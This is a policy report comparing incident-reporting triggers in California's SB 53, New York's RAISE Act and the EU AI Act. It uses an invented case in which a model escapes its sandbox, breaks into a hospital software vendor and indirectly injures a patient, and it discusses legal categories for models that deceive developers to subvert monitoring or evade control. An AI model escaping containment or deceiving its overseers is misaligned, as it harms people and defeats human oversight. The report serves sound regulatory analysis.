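# Lower reporting thresholds and pre-harm information in frontier AI transparency laws

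## What these laws ask companies to report, and when

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage the models' risks and to report certain things that go wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. A frontier model is, roughly, one of the largest general-purpose models of its time. The laws identify it by the amount of computation used to train it, which is easier to measure than what the model can do. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used for later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

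Few companies work at that scale. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, names six members in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI clearly works at that scale too. The number of models above the threshold is less certain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Yet Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had already counted more than thirty above 10^25 by June 2025. Both counts are outsiders' estimates, so neither is very reliable.

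A transparency law requires a company to write down its safety practices and report specified events, with fines if it doesn't (up to $1 million per violation in California), but leaves decisions about training and releasing models to the company. A licensing law would instead require permission before a developer trained or released a model, an idea OpenAI promoted in 2023, according to CSIS. A liability law would let the developer proceed without permission but make it pay for any damage afterwards, so the facts would tend to come out once there was a victim to sue. No federal law imposes the same requirements as these transparency laws. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

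### Which companies, and which events

Two thresholds determine how much information a government receives. The coverage threshold, based on computing power, revenue or spending, decides which companies a law binds. The reporting threshold decides which events those companies must report. A call for "lower thresholds" could mean lowering the coverage threshold, so that more companies report the same sorts of events, or lowering the reporting threshold, so that the same companies report more events.

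A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, is an example of a lower reporting threshold. It would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS reads those numbers as an attempt to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. The EU also sets a lower threshold than California, with its heavier duties starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. But the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that has already led to harm, so a law can cover many companies and still not require them to report incidents until after harm occurs.

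In California, all frontier developers must report incidents, regardless of revenue. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and file regular risk summaries.

Coverage thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that, as training runs keep growing, a threshold must either rise or cover a large number of models. California has planned for this with a yearly review of its definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, which the California Department of Technology describes in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could check if a model meets the threshold.

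### Hazards, near misses and harm

Suppose a company tests its models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the internet, and the sandbox has a flaw. The flaw is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm whether or not anything has happened yet. If a model gets out through the flaw and an engineer cuts the connection in time, the escape is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) places hazards and near misses in a life cycle. A hazard becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, and a situation can then produce a near miss or a harm event.

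Pre-harm information is information about a model or an event that reaches a government before anyone gets hurt or suffers serious damage. Examples include a report of a flaw or a near miss, or a notice that a new model can do something dangerous, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, classes them as hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "incident" as an event that leads to harm and a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for the underlying condition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also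 accepts "near harm" events. It groups the EU's definition with the OECD's because both require harm to have occurred. SB 53 doesn't fit neatly into either group, because three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require harm, but the other, which covers a model that deceives its developer, does not.

The choice of definition affects which events companies would have to report. A statute requiring them to report "AI incidents" would exclude every breakout contained before it caused harm if it used the OECD's definition, but could include those breakouts if it used the database's.

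The meaning of "harm" also varies. Perset and Aranda include financial and reputational damage to organizations, so the OECD could count a break-in at another company as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A law limited to death or bodily injury would not cover it.

### What can set off a report

Harm that has already happened is the most common trigger in the current laws. There is usually little doubt that something happened, and the report can connect a visible injury to a cause that only the company knows about. But this trigger also produces reports later than any of the others. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will mostly receive news they already have.

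A near-miss or hazard trigger requires companies to report earlier, while there is still time to repair whatever failed. A government learns from these reports which safeguards failed and what stopped the event from getting worse. If AI resembles other fields, there would be many such events to learn from. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. The difficulty is that these triggers require a judgment about what "could have" caused harm, and someone at the company makes that judgment first.

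Under a capability trigger, a company reports when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, or crosses a measure that stands in for that ability, even if no accident has occurred. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records a voluntary version, in which Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. In the EU, notification is mandatory. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold or showing "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a reproduction of the Act's preamble, explains that the notice can come before training ends because companies plan and allocate the computing power in advance.

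A notice based on computing power shows that a large model is coming but gives little information about what it can do. Test results are more informative, but a notice based on them depends on the company running the tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to test less thoroughly, or not at all, if the duty to report begins only with a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment.

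The last trigger is a regular deadline. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This gives the government regular information on models it might otherwise never hear about, without any dispute over whether an event qualifies. But how early the information arrives depends on when an event falls between filings, and something that happens the day after a quarterly filing may not appear in a summary until three months later.

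### Publishing and filing

SB 53 requires companies to publish some information and file other information confidentially with a state agency. Large developers publish their safety frameworks. All frontier developers publish a report when they release a new model, and may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security if they keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public records law, according to the copy at AGORA. From 2027, the public will get an annual report on the incidents, with the details anonymized and aggregated.

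Companies usually have to file early information confidentially with an agency first, because a description of an unrepaired security flaw is as useful to an attacker as it is to the agency. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking the information. Arnold and Llerena note how much academics and rival companies' employees helped explain an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 once the facts were public. They want agencies to be able to share filings with officials who can act on them, and to warn the public when that is safe.

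### Why earlier, and why not

An official who hears of a flaw before it injures anyone can warn other companies that share it. Early reports also help legislators, who face what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls an "evidence dilemma." If they act too soon, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed. Reports of what models actually do give them evidence for the next law.

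One objection to lower reporting thresholds is that each report takes up staff time, often during an emergency, and creates a file of secrets that could be stolen. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that tight deadlines would produce unreliable reports. It would rather have companies share near misses voluntarily. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so its arguments deserve some skepticism, but Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries, also warn against thresholds so low that the agency receives more reports than it can handle.

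Vague reporting requirements are equally worrying because they make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise in which companies must report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but reporting near misses is voluntary. Whether that would be enough depends on companies choosing to report embarrassing near misses while competing fiercely, which Wei and Heim doubt they can be relied on to do.

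### An invented case

Alder is an imaginary frontier developer with an unreleased model. On January 12, the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done, and so passes the danger level for hacking in Alder's safety framework. On February 3, during another test, it finds a hole in its sandbox and reaches the internet. A monitor cuts the connection within minutes, before the model has touched anything outside. Alder's patch is inadequate, and on February 20 the model gets out by a similar route. It breaks into a company that makes scheduling software for hospitals, copies some files, and leaves a setting changed. On March 9, the altered software drops an urgent appointment, and a patient suffers an injury that prompt treatment would have prevented.

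| Stage | Capability trigger | Near-miss trigger | Harm trigger | Quarterly filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 12: test result | Fires | No | No | No |
| February 3: contained breakout | Already fired | Fires | No | No |
| February 20: intrusion | Already fired | Fires again | Only if damage to a company counts | No |
| March 9: injury | Already fired | Already fired | Fires | No |
| March 31: quarter ends | Already fired | Already fired | Already fired | Fires |

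The capability trigger is met eight weeks before the one for bodily injury, but reporting deadlines shorten that lead. If Alder has two weeks to give notice of the test result, the government learns of it by January 26, eight days before the first breakout. If Alder has fifteen days to report the near miss, as SB 53 allows for the incidents it covers, it could file as late as February 18. The agency would then have two days before the intrusion to read the report and ask whether the patch works. The reporting period begins only when the company discovers the event, so if the monitor had missed the first breakout, Alder would have had nothing to report.

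The quarterly filing does worst in this example only because of when the quarter ends. If the quarter had ended on January 31, the government would have had the test result three days before the breakout. Even the March filing might omit the breakout if, as in California, it only has to summarize the company's risk assessments.

The wording of a law matters most at the intrusion stage. A harm trigger that includes property damage might cover the intrusion, depending on the law's damage threshold, while one limited to death or bodily injury would not apply until a patient was hurt or killed. A near-miss trigger covers the intrusion regardless of the damage, because a break-in at a hospital supplier could plainly have hurt someone.

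The example makes the early triggers look better than they should, because its author knew it would end in an injury, which an agency reading Alder's report on February 18 would not know. If the ratio of near misses to harms in AI is close to the highest hospital estimate, the report might be one of three hundred, nearly all about breakouts that caused no harm.

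## 2023 to early 2026: from reports of increased risk to reports of injury in US law

The first US reporting duty for frontier models came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training very large models or planned to, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Legislators in California and New York then tried to require companies to report incidents that raised the risk of a disaster, but they gave up most of that requirement between 2024 and early 2026. Under the laws both states ended up with, companies mostly have to report an incident only after someone has been injured.

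### A federal duty with no incident trigger

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry for national defense. The order's reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

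Companies above the threshold had to keep the department informed about their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which anyone needs to run a copy) and how they protected the weights from theft. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, this meant any results the company already had on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired a very large computer cluster had to report its location and computing power.

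In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. A company would have notified the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the same subjects, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to qualify.

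Under the order, the government could have learned about a model before training started, and about worrying test results even if the company never released the model. But the order did not require companies to run the tests, so a company that tested very little would have had few results to report. Its rules for frontier developers also did not require a report when an accident happened. If a model had broken out of its sandbox the day after a filing, the company could have waited for the next round of questions, which might not have covered the incident.

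President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. The duty existed only by executive order and had lasted less than fifteen months.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California had meanwhile tried to enact its own law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024. Reporting was a small part of the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. It also would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

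The bill defined a safety incident as any of four kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The first was a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested. The second was the theft, leak, misuse or escape of a model's weights. The third was the failure of an important technical or administrative control, and the fourth was unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general after learning of an incident, or of facts that gave them good reason to believe one had occurred.

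This definition did not require an injury. A company would have had to report a theft of weights within three days of learning of it if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. That condition could have excluded many events. A company whose model had escaped a sandbox for ten minutes, for example, could have argued that the escape had not made mass casualties more likely. But it would have had to be ready to defend that argument for every such event, and could not have waited to see if anyone was hurt.

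Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to its coverage threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. None of these objections concerned incident reports. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public.

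### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The report recommended "adverse event reporting," a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm that a drug or device may have caused. The group preferred a hybrid system in which developers must report and users may. Developers know far more than governments about what their models do, and the group thought that pooling reports from developers and users would narrow this gap and help regulators and companies fix problems together. The report called such a system a "critical first step" toward judging whether any further regulation was worth its cost.

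The passages that the committee and the bill's supporters relied on do not set a reporting threshold, but they list near misses, along with medical complications and equipment malfunctions, among the things governments learn about from this kind of monitoring in other fields. A law requiring companies to report near misses would therefore have been consistent with the report.

The report also quoted warnings that companies had published about their own models. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. No incident had occurred in either case, so a trigger based on incidents would not have covered them. The Assembly committee used these examples to argue for adding a capability trigger to Wiener's new bill.

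### SB 53 in July 2025

SB 53 was much more modest than SB 1047. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and required companies to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents. "This Bill is not about liability, it's about transparency," Wiener told a hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a California news organization.

The draft of July 8, 2025 had four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which required no harm. A company would have had to report any theft of its model weights or unauthorized access to them. It would also have had to report any model that deceived it to get around its controls, unless the deception happened in a test meant to provoke it. The other two kinds required harm, but for one of them, loss of control of a model, lost money or damaged property was enough, even if nobody was injured.

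At the committee's hearing on July 16, Wiener agreed to add a fifth kind of incident, the first time a model reached a danger threshold that the developer had set in its own safety protocol. It was the only kind that a test result alone could trigger. Its weakness was that companies would choose the thresholds. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying, "They will be defining their own safety protocols." A company could have set its thresholds high to avoid filing reports, but it would have had to publish them, and outsiders could have compared them with its competitors'.

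The committee also compared the bill's 15-day deadline with the 72-hour deadline in a New York bill, and asked whether the attorney general was the right person to receive an emergency report. It kept the 15 days but added a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an imminent danger. Other amendments added yearly outside audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put people at risk. The committee approved the bill with no votes against it.

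### What changed by September

The bill came back to the committee on September 11. It needed a second hearing because the Assembly had "substantially amended" it on the floor, Bauer-Kahan said in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The new text had gone into print only the week before, and it became law without further changes to the definition of an incident.

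| Event | July 8 draft | Committee amendments, July 16 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them | Reportable in itself | Reportable in itself | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable, but fewer risks count |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
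| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Not covered | Reportable | Not covered |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the main changes to the bill and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns." One change limited some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm." The list omits the removal of the fifth trigger, even though it was the bill's earliest warning. The changes also removed the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of having to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, companies would send confidential summaries to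 the state.

Although the final September text made fewer events reportable, it extended the reporting duty to more companies. The July amendments had exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less from the whole bill, but the September text required every frontier developer to report incidents.

### The four kinds of incident in the enacted law

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The relevant wording is in section 22757.11(d) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

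It begins with "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury." If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would have no duty to report the theft under this part until somebody was hurt because of it. Even then, the developer might never find out, because it would have to learn what the thieves had done with their copy and trace a particular injury to it.

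Some summaries of SB 53 include damage to property in this part, probably because the Act has two definitions of a critical safety incident. The other definition, in a whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code, adds "damage to, or loss of, property" to the possible results of a theft. It helps determine which employees the law protects, because protection goes to staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not affect what the company must report to the state.

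Next comes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
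- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This part requires harm, but enough property damage would qualify even without death or injury. The most natural reading is that the harm must reach the catastrophic scale. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that a smaller harm of the same type also counts, but little in the Act supports that. The Act also excludes falls in share value, so a cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $2 billion would not qualify on that ground alone.

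The third kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." One injured person is enough, and the injury does not have to be serious. The Act does not define "loss of control," so readers could disagree about whether it covers a model that ignored an instruction, escaped its sandbox or was hijacked. Under any reading, an escape that only damages computers or exposes private files does not meet this part of the definition.

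The remaining kind is the only one that requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. A model that lies to its users or tricks another company's security system does not qualify unless it also deceives its developer. The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," so deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else can still qualify. It must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

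That last condition, which was not in the July draft, is close to SB 1047's test of increased risk. The 2024 bill applied the test to stolen weights, failed controls and unrequested behavior, but the 2025 law applies it only to deception. The test is also difficult to use because the Act does not define a baseline for the risk or how much of an increase is material. The company whose model was deceptive is the first to judge whether the increase meets the test.

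Employees can report somewhat more than their employers must. A covered employee can go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no injury has occurred. The state could therefore learn of a danger earlier than it would from any incident report. But this depends on one person being willing to speak up, and the September amendments removed contractors, including outside testers, from the list of protected people.

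### Deadlines and fines

A California developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later if it learns more, which partly answers the trade groups' complaint that companies may not have all the facts within 15 days.

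A company has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. This duty covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so in most cases it applies only after the first injury, when more may follow. Suppose a model escapes and starts interfering with a hospital's ventilators, but nobody has been injured yet. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes, the event is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour duty does not apply.

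The legislature's staff seem to have missed this. One example the committee's September analysis gave of what a company must report immediately was the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the final wording, a finished weapon that nobody had released and that had not made anyone ill would fit none of the four parts unless the model had also deceived its developer.

Fines can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report an incident but faces no civil penalty under the Act for failing to do so. For a company with revenue in the billions, even the maximum fine is small compared with the damage that news of a serious incident might do to its reputation.

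### New York's RAISE Act

New York made the same change faster and started closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined a safety incident as one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." The four were almost the same as in SB 1047: a model acting in a way no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, the critical failure of a control, and unauthorized use.

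The version that passed kept this approach. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, describes a two-part definition covering known cases of critical harm and events that showed an increased risk of it. The first RAISE Act therefore covered events that had not hurt anyone, but the risk had to be of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the law firm Willkie (2025) noted.

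Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after reaching a deal with legislators to replace it. She agreed to sign the original text, and they agreed to pass her changes in the new year. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that tech companies had lobbied against the bill and that Hochul had proposed scaling it back.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that largely copies California's SB 53. The new article adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident, including the requirement of death or bodily injury for stolen weights and for loss of control. It omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI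 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul's office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline and worded it more carefully than California did. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's rule has the same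 gap as California's, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

### Alder under each version

The example of an imaginary company, Alder, shows how much the wording matters. Alder's model passed a danger level for hacking on January 12, broke out of its sandbox on February 3 and indirectly injured a patient on March 9. The table assumes that each version was in force and that Alder discovered every event, including its model's part in the injury, on the day it happened.

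| Version | First event that counts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Contained breakout, if it raised the risk of critical harm | February 6 |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Contained breakout, if it showed a higher risk of critical harm | February 6 |
| SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | Hacking test result | January 27 |
| SB 53 as enacted | Patient's injury | March 24 |
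| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Patient's injury | March 12 |

Under the July amendments, Alder would have reported to California eight weeks earlier than under the law the state passed. Under New York's shorter deadline, the report would come only twelve days earlier, because both states' deadlines start after the injury. If other patients were still in danger on March 9, Alder would also have to alert an appropriate authority by the next day.

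The assumption of same-day discovery favors the enacted laws. Alder could see the breakout in its own logs, but the injury happened in someone else's hospital, through a third company's software, and it might take months for anyone to connect the injury to the breakout. The two rows for February 6 favor the older bills, because Alder could have argued that a breakout lasting a few minutes was irrelevant to the risk of mass casualties.

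### Who wanted narrower laws, and why

In California, the organized opposition came mostly from business and technology associations. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, warned in July that companies could face investigations over what others assumed a model might do rather than "what it has demonstrably done." The group was criticizing the bill's whole approach to catastrophic risk, but its point is also a good argument for a harm trigger, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same escape had made a catastrophe more likely.

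The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations objected in particular to the incident definitions. They asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. They also argued that a developer could not report incidents in products other companies built from its models, because it did not control those products.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit for deception. Language models often say false things, and without some test of seriousness a company might have had to report hundreds of trivial cases or guess which ones the state wanted. The complaint about other companies' products is weaker, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company would not have been at fault for failing to report one it could not have known about.

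Neither argument justifies the change to the part on stolen weights. The theft of a model's weights is about as clear as events in this field get, and the developer is best placed to notice it. The injury requirement made the trigger harder to apply, because the developer now also has to find out what happened after the theft.

The best defense of the narrower laws is political, since SB 53 became law and the more demanding SB 1047 never took effect. Supporters could also argue that companies would be able to comply with SB 53. Anthropic, which backed the bill in September, wrote in its letter to the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow," and that competitors would otherwise have growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive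 technical mandates." A law that every major developer obeys may well produce more information than a stricter one that a governor vetoes or that companies spend years fighting in court.

But Anthropic's evidence of existing practice was about published safety policies and reports on new models. It included no example of a company already reporting its own incidents to a government. Such reporting was the newest part of the bill and the part legislators had narrowed most in September. The letter doesn't show that companies would have refused to report a theft of model weights.

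The bill may also not have needed the injury wording to pass. SB 53 had cleared the committee without opposition in July, when it still had three triggers that required no harm, and New York's legislature had passed a definition based on increased risk the month before. The obstacle in both states may have been the governor's signature. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Hochul signed the original RAISE Act only in exchange for its replacement. But the harm wording did not win over the trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had seen the September 5 text when they wrote to the committee again. They thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They now objected to the quarterly summaries and to the $1 million fine, which they called excessive for "a possible paperwork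 error," and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized.

New York could also argue for consistency with California. In December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) warned companies about "critical differences" between the two states, particularly in reporting speed and in the definition of harm. The 2026 amendment removed the second difference. A developer can now use one set of definitions to decide what to report in both states, which saves work and reduces the chance of a mistake. New York could have kept this advantage and still required more by adopting California's four kinds of incident and adding its own trigger for stolen weights or failed controls. Instead, it dropped its broader definition, so its law no longer covers any event that California's excludes.

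## 2024 to 2026: notices before release and incident reports in the European Union

The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, the year Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Like Biden's order, the Act requires companies to tell the government about a very large model before anything has gone wrong. It also requires them to report incidents, mostly after harm has occurred, as the California and New York laws do. Companies send both kinds of information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose models. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

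The Act gives little detail about what companies must send. Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and which includes a chapter on safety and security by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, and the European Commission expects them to report how they intend to meet those duties, according to its page on submitting documents.

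### Notice that a large model is coming

The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale damage that is specific to the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, and it can learn this well before training ends.

The notice can contain very little information. According to the European Commission, it must include what is needed to show that the model meets the legal test, which for most models will be an estimate of computing power. It does not have to include safety test results, and a company that has only just started training won't have any. The company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

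If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk once it finds out. It can also designate smaller models, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models than any current US state law, so the Commission should hear about more models than California does, and sooner.

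### What signatories send before and at release

Companies that sign the Code also send the AI Office a safety framework, which covers how they manage risk in general, and a report on each model. "Release" here means placing the model on the EU market.

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (the Act) | Evidence that the model passes, or will pass, the threshold | Within two weeks of the company knowing |
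| Safety and security framework (the Code) | How the company tests for risks, and which risks it will accept | Within about five weeks of the notice, and at least a week before release |
| Model report (the Code) | Test results, safeguards and the case for release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |

For early warning, the most useful part of the framework is a forecast. Companies sort dangerous capabilities into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. An official could learn from this that a company expects its models to become much better at hacking within a year, before the company has trained such a model.

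The model report contains much more evidence. The company must describe the model and its safeguards, and explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also provide all the test results relevant to those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's summary.

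The report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, what techniques it intends to use over the next six months, and how its future models may differ. A change that has made a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, for example, belongs in the report because it could make monitoring less effective. Companies must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models on the market.

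This information arrives late for a government that wants to act before release. A company can submit the model report on release day, and the Code doesn't require it to delay release while the AI Office reads the report. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can file a shorter interim version and send the rest up to three weeks later, so the public may be using the model for weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

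The AI Office sees the framework and the model report in full, apart from any redactions to the model report that national security law requires. The Office's confidentiality rules then apply, and the public gets summarized versions where the Code requires them. EU regulators can also share some information with their American counterparts.

### An incident definition written for something else

The binding duty to report incidents is one clause of the Act, Article 55(1)(c). Developers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay." How much this covers depends on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. It is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

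- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is broader than California's. Pollution or discrimination by an AI system could qualify, and the definition does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But it lists only events that have already harmed a person, a right or a thing.

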